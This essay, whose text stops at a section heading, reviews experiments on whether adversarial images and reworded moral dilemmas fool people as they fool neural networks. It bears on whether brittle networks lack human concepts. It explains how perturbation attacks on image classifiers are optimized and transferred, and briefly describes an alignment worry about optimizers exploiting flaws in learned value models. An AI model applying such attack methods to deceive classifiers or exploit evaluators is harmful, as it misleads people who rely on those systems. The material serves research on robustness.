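# Human errors on adversarial images and reworded moral dilemmas, and what they imply for the claim that brittle networks lack human concepts

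## The argument from brittleness and the reply that people err too

Artificial neural networks learn from examples to label pictures, answer questions and write text. The best are very accurate, but they are also brittle, meaning that a change to the input that should not matter can reverse the answer. Some researchers take this as a sign that a network does not use the concepts people use, however accurate it is. Others reply that people also change their answers for bad reasons, and that nobody concludes from this that people lack human concepts.

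*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem for images with a photograph of a bear and a very slightly altered copy. It also shows the difference between the two, scaled up so that readers can see it. A network labels the original a bear and the copy a truck, while a person who glances at both sees a bear each time and takes any difference for noise.

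The evidence that rewording changes people's moral choices is much older than the evidence on adversarial images. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. They chose between 400 people dying for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The certain option was the same in both versions (200 live, 400 die), but only 22 percent of the second group chose it.

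Each group saw only one version, so the study did not observe any individual changing an answer. But if the two groups were alike, a gap of 50 points means that at least about half the students would have chosen differently had they received the other version. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Psychologists call this a framing effect, meaning a change in judgment caused by how a case is presented rather than by its facts. Tversky and Kahneman compare it to an error of sight, like judging the taller of two neighbouring mountains to be the shorter after moving to a different viewpoint.

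The altered bear came from a computer search for a change that would mislead the network, whereas Tversky and Kahneman wrote their two versions by hand, in ordinary English.

### How an attack on a classifier works

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. If one pixel becomes slightly redder, the probabilities shift slightly. An attacker who has the network's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) can calculate, for every pixel at once, which direction of change makes "truck" more probable. The attacker moves all the pixels a small step that way, recalculates and repeats, keeping each pixel within a fixed limit of its original value. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, write the goal as minimizing −log P(target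 label | altered image), with no pixel changed by more than ε.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimization, that is meant to make a system give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The words "intentionally worst-case" are the important ones, because random noise of the same strength isn't chosen to cause errors. The perturbation size, epsilon (ε), is the most that any pixel may change on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. At epsilon 2, a pixel with the value 120 can end up anywhere from 118 to 122. Elsayed and colleagues used an epsilon of 32 for most of their images, a change large enough for people to notice on a screen.

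Elsayed and colleagues also correct two common misreadings of the term "adversarial example", which refers to the whole altered image. The alteration does not have to be invisible, and the image is defined by the mistake it causes, whether or not the answer differs from what people would say. If the definition were departure from human judgment, nobody could make an adversarial example for a human being, and the question of whether people are vulnerable would have a trivial answer. Identifying a mistake requires a standard of correctness, which is less simple than it sounds for photographs, since a perturbed picture is no longer a photograph of anything. Elsayed and colleagues treat the label people gave to the clean picture as correct, assuming that a small perturbation does not turn a cat into a dog.

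In a direct attack, the attacker optimizes a perturbation with full access to the system it is used against. In a transferred attack, the attacker optimizes the perturbation on one system and then tries it on another. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, reported that images built to fool one network often fool others, including networks with a different number of layers or different training pictures. Researchers have had to rely on transferred attacks with people because nobody can read off a brain's parameters and use them to calculate a perturbation. A person who looks at an image optimized on networks therefore faces a transferred attack, while the network that called the bear a truck faced a direct one.

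### Patterns that people do not notice

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the errors caused by such small changes to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes alter patterns that do predict the right label but that people don't notice.

For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature f as any rule that turns an image x into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero. It is robust if it still correlates with the label after an adversary alters each image to weaken that correlation, E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, where the minimum is over all permitted perturbations δ. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but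 a small perturbation can make it predict the wrong one. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

In the experiment behind the proposal, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They perturbed each one until an ordinary network put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. For example, a picture of a dog, faintly perturbed towards "cat", was labelled "cat". To a person the whole collection looks mislabelled. They trained new networks only on these pictures and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. The new network got 63.3 percent right when the false labels had been picked at random, and 43.7 percent when every picture of one class had received the same false label. Normal training gives 95.3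 percent, and guessing would give 10 percent.

I find no way to read the lower figure as luck, and it is the more telling of the two.

Every dog in that set has the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people can see would have learned to mislabel every dog. The correct answers must have come from the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because a pattern counts as fragile only relative to a human choice about which images are alike. They allowed in a footnote that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones and may be easier to interpret than they look, while *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) rejects their account, as its title indicates. The subject is still open,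 and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) revisits it.

### Shortcuts, and what it is to have a concept

Fragile patterns of this kind are shortcuts, cues that usually go with the right answer and are used in place of what makes it right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many examples. One network recognized cows well only when they were on grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognizing which hospital had taken them, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did badly on scans from new hospitals. Animals use shortcuts too, as when rats, which have poor colour vision, seemed to tell apart subtle colours on the walls of a maze because they were smelling the paint.

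To illustrate the logic, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it had learned to rely on position, so it did no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the answer.

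Having a concept here means sorting cases, including unfamiliar ones, by what makes them belong to it. The network in the toy example fails this test for "star", but a child who has only ever seen stars in one corner would probably pass. The definition concerns a system's behavior across cases and leaves open what goes on inside it. To apply it, somebody also has to say what makes a case belong. For stars that is shape, though Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". People agree much less about what makes a case belong to evaluative concepts such as harm or fairness.

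### The argument and the reply

Few authors argue in full that brittle networks lack human concepts, but many lean towards that conclusion. Veerabadran and colleagues write that networks' susceptibility to adversarial images "may point to a fundamental difference between human and machine perception", and then test whether it does. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* notes that such images have cast doubt on whether machine vision really resembles ours, but disputes the inference. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the worry that engineers may think they have trained a machine to recognize birds when it has learned "a squiggly alien set" that excludes obvious birds and includes obvious non-birds.

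Written out, the argument from brittleness runs:

1. Whoever has a concept gives the same answer about a case when nothing relevant to the concept has changed.
2. Neural networks give different answers when nothing relevant has changed.
3. So neural networks lack the concept.

The human-error reply denies the first premise:

4. People have the concepts in question.
5. People also give different answers, at times, when nothing relevant has changed.
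6. So premise 1 is false, and the conclusion in 3 does not follow.

The reply accepts premise 2. It claims only that failing this test cannot show that networks lack human concepts, not that networks have them.

### What hangs on it for AI

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, care about the answer because of the hope that a system trained on enough human text and images might learn human evaluative concepts without anyone having to write them down, just as it learns that faces have nostrils. Under the related natural abstraction hypothesis, very different learners will settle on much the same concepts because those concepts are useful for prediction. Brittleness counts as evidence against both ideas. A comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth's plan for checking the hypothesis, cites adversarial perturbations as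 a sign that networks and people have different learning biases.

The practical danger of brittleness arises when a powerful system searches for the action that a network rates as best. Even if the network judges nearly every ordinary action correctly, a search through millions of strange possibilities may find one that it rates as excellent and people would think terrible. This would be the same kind of error as with the altered bear, but with worse consequences. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected the usual training methods to leave "weird squiggles" of this kind in whatever a network learns. Christiano guessed that larger networks with more data, trained against attacks, would probably become robust to them. The essay tentatively favours Christiano's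 view, partly because people share some of the errors of networks trained in this way. But a reader commented that if people's own grasp of their values has adversarial examples, then asking people for the right labels is risky too.

### What the evidence has to supply

A single human error refutes premise 1 as it stands. But a defender can weaken it to say that anyone who has a concept mostly keeps the same answer, or keeps it when given time to look. Whether a weaker version would still separate networks from people depends on how large the human errors are, what pattern they follow, and whether people can correct them.

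The size of these effects on people varies widely. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) put the bias in people's choices at 2 to 3 percent for photographs perturbed at epsilon 2. Rewording the disease problem moved choices by 50 points. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings, but that their answers suffer much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing.

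The pattern of people's errors matters because errors can be random or lean in a particular direction. If perturbing a picture of a bear towards "truck" makes people slightly more inclined to say "truck", then people and networks are responding to something in common. If it only makes people less sure that they see a bear, it may just have made the picture harder to recognise. The evidence is disputed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate the labels machines will give, whereas *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks dropped to near chance under tighter controls.

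An error that disappears when people see the case more clearly is easier to reconcile with their having the concept than one that persists however often they look again. Tversky and Kahneman offered 150 people two choices together: a sure gain of $240 or a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73 percent, took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Only 3 percent gambled on the gain and took the sure loss, although that pair is better whatever happens. It gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, while the popular pair gives the same chances of winning $240 and losing $760. When Tversky and Kahneman did the addition for another 86 people, all 86 chose the better pair. The mistake had persisted when they used real payoffs with a modified version of the separate choices.

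## Experiments with adversarial photographs, shown briefly and without a time limit

People can usually see a photograph more clearly if they look at it for longer, but the first careful test of adversarial photographs on people gave them very little time. Elsayed and colleagues showed each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and then covered it up. They first called their study *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*. They later changed the title to specify "Time-Limited Humans", which is more accurate.

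Elsayed and colleagues showed the photographs briefly for two reasons. First, people who can study a photograph of a cat for as long as they like will call it a cat nearly every time, and a slight pull towards "dog" can't show up in a score close to 100 percent. After a glimpse, people get some ordinary pictures wrong, so a weak influence can change the number of errors. Second, visual cortex has many times more connections running backwards, from later stages of processing to earlier ones, than running forwards, and the backward ones take time to have an effect. The networks in the study had no backward connections, so they processed each picture in a single forward pass. Elsayed and colleagues hoped that cutting the picture off early would limit people to little more than that.

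The 2018 experiment could not show which of these reasons is correct, and the difference matters. If a short exposure only makes errors easier to count, then the influence is also present in everyday viewing but hidden by much stronger evidence about what the picture shows. If a short exposure stops the brain from fully processing the picture, then the experiment tested only part of human vision, and anyone who defends the argument from brittleness can reply that the concept comes in during the part left out.

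### How the researchers made the pictures

People can only be tested with adversarial images made to fool other systems, so Elsayed and colleagues made images to fool ten networks at once, hoping that an image that fooled all ten would also fool a person. They had some reason to hope so, because earlier work had found that an image that fools five networks is extremely likely to fool a sixth.

The ten networks came in six designs and were all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet has a thousand categories, some as specific as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", so the researchers merged some of them into six familiar categories in three pairs: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. A network's probability for "dog" was the sum of its probabilities for all the breeds.

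To attack the ten together, they combined the probabilities with a geometric mean:

P(y | X) ∝ exp( average over k of log Fₖ(y | X) )

Here Fₖ(y | X) is the probability that network k gives to label y for picture X. Suppose nine networks give "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it 0.001. The ordinary average is still 0.81, but the geometric mean is only 0.46. A search that maximizes the geometric mean therefore has to raise the tenth network's probability to get a high score. For their main test, the researchers kept only the pictures that fooled all ten networks.

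They also added a layer to each network that roughly imitates the retina. The human eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its gaze, so a faint pattern at the edge of a picture could change a network's answer but be invisible to someone looking at the middle. The layer blurs the picture more towards its edges, by an amount based on measurements from macaque monkeys and on the size and distance of the screen. This limited the attack to patterns that a viewer could in principle see. The layer may not have mattered much, since Veerabadran and colleagues later used the same kind and could not detect a reliably stronger effect on people when it was added.

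Before showing the pictures to people, Elsayed and colleagues tested them on two networks outside the ten, one of which had been trained on adversarial images. Both networks labelled 96 to 100 percent of the original photographs correctly. The altered cats and dogs fooled them 87 and 89 percent of the time, the spiders and snakes 85 and 87 percent, and the vegetables 57 and 74 percent.

### A glimpse, a mask and two buttons

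The 38 viewers sat 61 cm from the screen. In each trial they looked at a cross for up to a second, then saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten masks followed, each a random high-contrast pattern shown for 20 milliseconds, to interfere with any further processing of the picture. The viewers then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, for instance "cat" or "dog". Each person did between 140 and 950 trials. The researchers had removed pictures with large lawns from the cat-and-dog set because nearly all of them showed dogs, so viewers could have answered "dog" whenever they saw green.

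People might make more mistakes on altered pictures than on clean ones simply because the altered ones are noisier. So the researchers also made a version of each picture in which they flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation has the same strength and much the same texture, but it no longer lines up with the cat. Flipped perturbations fooled the two outside networks at most 1.5 percent of the time. If people do worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, its strength alone can't be the reason.

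A mundane explanation remains. An attack on a picture of a cat may obscure the ears and muzzle, while the same attack flipped upside down falls on the carpet. People would then make mistakes because they couldn't see the ears, not because anything looked like a dog.

To deal with this, Elsayed and colleagues added trials in which the only answers were "cat" and "dog" and neither was correct. They took a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed it towards "cat" or "dog" at an epsilon of 40, and kept it if it fooled at least seven of the ten networks. Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives viewers no reason to choose one answer over the other. A bias towards "dog" wouldn't explain the results either, because half the pictures were perturbed towards "cat", so a viewer who always answered "dog" would match the perturbation exactly half the time. A match rate reliably above 50 percent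 has to come from the direction of the perturbation.

People chose the targeted label more than half the time in all three groups. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for vegetables. People also answered fastest in the group with the strongest effect, which Elsayed and colleagues take as a sign of confidence. Three groups are very few to base a correlation on, but the researchers found the same relation within each group.

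When one of the buttons was correct, viewers were less accurate on the altered pictures than on either the clean or the flipped ones. The difference from the flipped pictures was clear for cats and dogs and for vegetables (p < 0.001 in both) but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Yet the spider and snake pictures had swayed viewers most when neither button was correct. The weaker evidence may be due entirely to the smaller number of people who did that task (24, against 35 and 32 for the other two).

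Veerabadran and colleagues report that, averaged over the three groups, people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with upright perturbations than with flipped ones (95 percent confidence interval). The same upright perturbations fooled the two outside networks more than half the time in every group.

The 2023 paper can supply this figure because it reports the same experiment. Its Experiment 1 has 38 participants, ten networks, exposures of 63 or 71 milliseconds and between 140 and 950 trials per person, and according to its data statement, the experiment "was originally presented in Elsayed et al., 2018". Listing the 2018 result and Experiment 1 as two findings therefore counts the same 38 people twice. The papers aren't independent in authorship either, since all seven of the 2018 paper's authors are among the 2023 paper's eleven.

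### The same pictures with time to look

Elsayed and colleagues say that in most cases the true content of a picture was obvious to anyone who looked at it for longer. In *Adversarial examples for humans*, a talk about this work, Elsayed (2021) described a picture of a spider that about 70 percent of viewers took for a snake after a glimpse. He said everyone would call it a spider if they looked at it properly. But the 2018 paper has limited formal evidence on long viewing, and for some of the example pictures that evidence comes from an email survey of 13 people.

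At least one image was an exception. A photograph of a cat, perturbed towards "dog", looks like a dog even after long viewing, although the outline of the cat's head and its long white whiskers remain visible. Elsayed and colleagues ask whether the picture is now objectively a dog or still a cat that fools people, and leave the question open.

Veerabadran and colleagues later gave the cat-and-dog task to 50 people online, who had no time limit. They got 13.5 percent of the altered pictures wrong, against 8.9 percent of the control pictures. The altered pictures therefore generally did not fool them, even at the large epsilon of 32. But the gap of 4.6 points was within the range of 4 to 9 points for brief viewing.

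These results therefore don't establish that the effect goes away when people have time. The comparison between brief and untimed viewing is loose, because the range for brief viewing covers all three groups and the untimed viewers were different people using their own screens. Veerabadran and colleagues read the untimed gap as a sign that the perturbation partly hides what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and they accept that this could also explain some of the brief effect. That is possible, but the untimed test can't separate a perturbation that hides the cat from one that suggests a dog, because every trial had a correct answer.

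A better design would show the same people the same pictures twice, first briefly and then without a time limit. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) showed 24 observers each picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, and later for as long as they wanted. The second time, they took two seconds on average and found the task very easy. With adversarial photographs, this design would directly measure how many mistakes extra time removes.

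### Pairs of nearly identical pictures

By 2020 Elsayed had described two limits of the first study. The effect had appeared only when people saw the images briefly, and the perturbations were much larger than those needed to fool a network, for which an epsilon below 8 is usually enough. Smaller perturbations would hardly have changed people's labels, so the group dropped the labelling task.

In Experiments 2 to 5, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The pair stayed on the screen until the person chose. Epsilon was 2, 4, 8 or 16 in Experiments 2 to 4 and always 16 in Experiment 5.

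Each participant did 104 trials online. Eight had an obvious answer, such as an ordinary dog next to an ordinary cat, and the session ended for anyone who failed one of these, or two in Experiment 4. The researchers told participants to use their own perceptual judgment and said their answers would be compared with a machine's. Because participants would view the images from different distances and angles, the researchers searched for perturbations that still worked after random rotation, shrinking and shifting.

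| Experiment | People | The two pictures | Choices of the predicted picture, above an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat altered to raise the networks' confidence in "cat", and the same cat altered to lower it | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | 396 | Something else altered towards "cat", and the same picture with the perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | 389 | Something else altered towards "cat", and the same picture altered towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |
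| 5 | 396 | Something else altered towards "cat" with one type of network, and with another type | 10 to 13 points |

"Cat" and "truck" stand in here for several categories, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. The intervals for Experiments 2 to 4 are for all four perturbation sizes combined. The bias grew with the perturbation size, epsilon.

The question in Experiment 2 is sensible, since both pictures show a cat and one may well look like a better example. But the perturbation might simply sharpen one cat and blur the other. Someone who always picked the sharper picture would then agree with the networks without being sensitive to anything particular about cats.

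Experiment 3 started from pictures of other things, because sharpening a picture of an omelette, for example, doesn't make it more like a cat. The mirrored perturbation used as a control matches the original in strength and in all its statistics. Mirroring left to right is a stricter control than turning upside down, because the two sides of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. But the same perturbation can stand out more in one place than in another, so people given a strange question might just pick whichever picture looked more distorted. In a separate test, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people saw the unmirrored versions as more distorted, but that perceived distortion did not account for the choices in Experiment 3.

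Experiment 4 handles the problem more neatly by asking two different questions about the same pair of pictures. In some blocks of trials people chose the picture that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. A person who always picks the more distorted picture gives the same answer both times, and so scores exactly 50 percent. A person can score higher only by changing their answers with the question. One difficulty remains, which is that people may have understood the questions in different ways, since it makes little sense to ask which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. This could well weaken a bias in the predicted direction, but it's hard to see how it would create one.

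The choice of categories limits what Experiment 4 shows. Its four pairs were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock, each pairing an animal with an object. In his talk, Elsayed said that people's agreement with the networks was "not very reliable" in an early version that used cat and dog, and he suggested that cats and dogs share too many features. The published result may therefore show only that people can pick up a faint hint of *animal*, rather than of *cat* specifically. The 2018 trials with no correct answer did separate cats from dogs, but with an epsilon of 40.

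Experiment 5 compared perturbations from two types of network. Convolutional networks apply small filters to each neighbourhood of a picture, while self-attention networks cut the picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other. People usually chose the picture that came from the self-attention networks. Perturbations from those networks follow the edges in a photograph more closely, and people's choices correlated weakly (0.16) with the strength of these edges. Veerabadran and colleagues ruled out differences in overall brightness and contrast. But they did not swap the question as in Experiment 4, so a preference for whichever picture had more visible structure could produce the same result. When they ran the Experiment 4 design separately for each type of network, people chose the predicted picture 51.5 percent of the time with convolutional networks and 52.5 percent with self-attention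 networks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers found no sign that a few odd pictures were responsible for the bias in Experiment 4. More conspicuous perturbations did not have a larger effect. Across pictures, the bias in people's choices correlated with the bias of a network outside the attacked group, but the correlations were only 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4, so a network's bias is a poor predictor of which pictures will sway people.

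### 52 percent against 85.3 percent

The most useful comparison comes from Experiment 4 at epsilon 2, where people chose the predicted picture on 52 percent of trials and a network chose it on 85.3 percent. The network had played no part in making the pictures, so it faced a transferred attack, as the people did.

Guessing alone would give 50 percent, so the raw figures make the two look closer than they are. Suppose the perturbation settles a share *s* of the choices and the rest are coin flips. Half of the coin flips will land on the predicted picture anyway, so the rate of predicted choices is

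r = s + (1 − s)/2

and therefore s = 2r − 1. For people this gives 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04, and for the network 2 × 0.853 − 1 = 0.706. On this reckoning the perturbation settles one choice in 25 for people and about seven in ten for the network.

An effect of this size would be too small to detect in any one person. If the researchers divided the 96 real trials evenly among the four perturbation sizes, each participant made 24 choices at epsilon 2 and would on average have picked the predicted picture 12.5 times instead of 12. But together, 389 people made more than 9,000 such choices. With that many choices, chance typically shifts the percentage by about half a point, so it is unlikely to produce an excess of two points.

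Sohl-Dickstein got a much stronger result when he showed a lecture audience a pair of pictures at epsilon 2. He estimated that about 50 percent more hands went up for the predicted picture, a split of 60 to 40. But this was only one pair, which he chose himself, and the audience could see each other's hands.

Inattention makes the human figure too low, because someone who isn't looking at the pictures will still be right half the time. But correcting for this wouldn't close much of the gap. Even if people had ignored the pictures on half the trials, the perturbation would have determined only 8 percent of their choices on the other half.

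The size of the gap also doesn't depend much on the coin-flip assumption. Another model assumes that each picture gives people an impression of how cat-like it is, that these impressions vary randomly from one look to the next, and that people choose the picture that seems more cat-like. Under this model, a rate of 52 percent requires an average difference between the two pictures of about 0.07 standard deviations, and a rate of 85.3 percent requires about 1.5. The ratio is roughly twenty to one, similar to the ratio between 71 percent and 4 percent.

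The comparison is unfair to the network in one respect. A trained classifier ordinarily gives the same answer every time it gets the same pair, so even a tiny preference for one picture determines its choice every time, whereas a person with an equally tiny preference would choose that picture only slightly more than half the time. Some of the gap between 4 and 71 percent may therefore come from noise in people's answers rather than a weaker response to the perturbation. The results for single pictures don't have this problem. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors when they had to say what one altered picture showed, even at epsilon 16, whereas networks change their answers completely.

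### A bias that never changes what people say they see

People can lean towards "cat" without ever calling an omelette a cat. Suppose a photograph contains 100 units of evidence for "omelette" and the perturbation adds one unit for "cat". Someone asked what the picture shows weighs 100 units against one and will say "omelette" every time. Someone asked which of two omelettes is more like a cat has the same 100 units for "omelette" in both pictures. These cancel, leaving a difference of one unit, plus any noise in the person's impressions, so the perturbation will tip a few of the choices.

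Participants mostly don't notice that the alterations influence their choices. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a plain account of the 2023 experiments, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary. They still saw the original object clearly. This fits a good deal of older research in which people use signals too weak to notice consciously.

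Researchers who study recognition usually want to exclude guesses. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), for instance, describes a test that lets people press a "Cannot tell" button instead of choosing one of ten labels, because a lucky guess would otherwise look like recognition. If the experiments with pairs had offered such a button, participants would probably have pressed it most of the time, and the effect would have disappeared because it comes from their guesses.

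The experiments with pairs therefore give only limited support to the human-error reply, which requires cases where people give different answers although nothing relevant has changed. A person who picks the omelette with the faint trace of a cat in it has not misjudged what either picture shows, and has arguably given the correct answer to an odd question about resemblance. The experiments do count against the idea that the patterns that mislead networks mean nothing to people. They also suggest that this sensitivity doesn't depend on a short exposure, since people showed the bias even when they could look for as long as they liked. But the only outright human mistakes in this line of research come from the labelling task at epsilon 32, where people made 4 to 9 extra errors per hundred glimpses and 4.6 per hundred without a time limit.

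### Later studies

No independent team seems to have repeated either study exactly. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) changed some picture credits and references in the 2023 paper but none of its results. Related work since 2024 has used different pictures, and some of it studies attacks designed from the start to target people.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found a far larger effect on people who had no time limit. The team trained a network to resist attacks on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. At an epsilon of 8, the strongest standard attack still made it misclassify 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures. Three people then labelled those 2,629 pictures, first in their altered form and then in the original. Their accuracy was on average 25 points lower on the altered ones.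 The team stopped treating the original label as correct for 727 of the pictures because too few raters could give it. On about 280 of these (39 percent), most of the raters chose the same wrong label as the network.

All three raters belonged to the research team, and they saw the originals after the altered versions, which they may have partly remembered. There was no flipped control. The pictures were also the ones most likely to confuse people, since each had already fooled a network trained to resist attack. A CIFAR-10 picture is only 32 pixels wide, so a perturbation has much less evidence of the original object to compete with. The 25 points therefore don't measure how easily adversarial photographs in general mislead people.

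But Bartoldson and colleagues also question whether these responses are mistakes. They call the 727 pictures "invalid", meaning that the original label no longer fits. Some no longer show anything clearly, while others clearly show a different class. If a picture of a horse has turned into a picture of a dog, the people and the network that call it a dog are right. Elsayed and colleagues had assumed that a small perturbation doesn't change the true class, but in pictures like these it does. Such pictures therefore aren't evidence that networks are brittle or that people make the same errors.

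Robust networks can also make errors that people do not. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four networks trained to resist attacks and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed, with one strongly favouring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". The pictures came from an image generator rather than from perturbed photographs. Sixty people sorted the resulting 1,008 pictures between the two labels, with no time limit. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 85 to 87 percent of the time, while each of the four networks predicted it between 48.6 and 51.3 percent.

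The second pair of figures is less damning than it sounds. The two networks gave opposite answers on every picture, so each person had to agree with exactly one of them, and the average agreement across the four networks had to be about 50 percent. The informative results are that people found the pictures fairly easy to sort and that no network matched their answers noticeably more often than the others did.

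Reznik and colleagues provide a better test with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures, so the earlier arithmetic does not apply to them. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. After correcting for chance agreement as before, the figures are about 35 percent and 63 percent. The search selected pictures on which networks of this kind disagree, so the gap is presumably smaller on ordinary photographs.

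## Whether people can tell what a network sees in a fooling image

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, asked people to guess which answer a machine had given to each picture, whereas people in the studies of perturbed photographs gave their own answers. Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names the objects in pictures, and warned them that its answers can be surprising.

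Many of the pictures were fooling images, which show no object, though a network confidently names one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made these pictures in 2015 with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes many variants of a pattern, keeps the ones a network is most confident about, and varies those. One form of the algorithm produces regular shapes such as stripes and curves, and another produces something like television static. Networks labelled a round golden blob "bagel" and a patch of static "robin". Nguyen and colleagues called such pictures "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they had not tested that on anybody.

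### Eight experiments

Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people online for each of seven experiments and 400 for the remaining one. They dropped anyone who didn't finish or who typically answered in under a second.

| Experiment | Pictures | Choices | People kept | People who beat chance | Average match with the machine | Guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 evolved patterns | The machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
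| 2 | The same 48 | The machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| 3a | The same 48 | All 48 labels | 161 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 3b | The same 48, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 4 | 8 patches of static | Which patch fits a given label | 167 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 100 altered handwritten digits | The nine wrong digits | 164 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
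| 6 | 22 photographs with noise in one corner | The machine's label or a random one | 195 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 7 | 106 computer-drawn objects with misleading textures | The machine's label or a random one | 368 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Two of these results may have simpler explanations. In Experiment 6, the noise made a network label a subway train as a milk can. The inventors of that attack had already noticed that their noise sometimes looks like a tiny version of the target object, so a viewer who picked "milk can" may just have spotted a small milk can. In Experiment 4, people improved over the trials, which Zhou and Firestone took as a sign that practice helps. But all eight patches stayed on the screen throughout, so people could also have improved by ruling out the ones they had already used.

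### Nine people in ten, one picture in ten

For every experiment, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who beat chance, but they gave the average match only for the first. The other averages in the table come from *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), in which Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's public data and ran five experiments of their own. A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), had already reanalysed the same data.

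The two measures differ most in Experiment 3. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses blindly will match the machine about once, so anyone who matched it twice counted as beating chance, even if they disagreed with it on the other 46 pictures. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who matched it exactly once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if everyone guessed blindly, about 26 percent would match the machine at least twice and 37 percent exactly once, giving a score of roughly 45 percent (26 + 37/2). The actual scores were 88 and 90 percent, but none of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the machine on even half the pictures.

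Firestone later defended the method by comparing it to a diet trial. Showing that 95 percent of dieters lost some weight, however little, is enough to refute the claim that a diet is totally ineffective. This is a fair answer to the claim that fooling images are "totally unrecognizable", but it doesn't show how much people and networks have in common, which depends on the size of the effect. After the same correction for lucky guesses as before, the image determined about 48 percent of choices in Experiment 1 and 8 percent in Experiment 3a.

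Agreement with the network also varied widely between pictures, which the average doesn't show. When Dujmović and colleagues scored the 48 patterns in Experiment 3b one by one, they found only one for which most people chose the network's label. That label was "chainlink fence", and the picture looks like a chainlink fence. For nearly four-fifths of the patterns, the most common choice was not the network's label.

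### An orange curve and four labels

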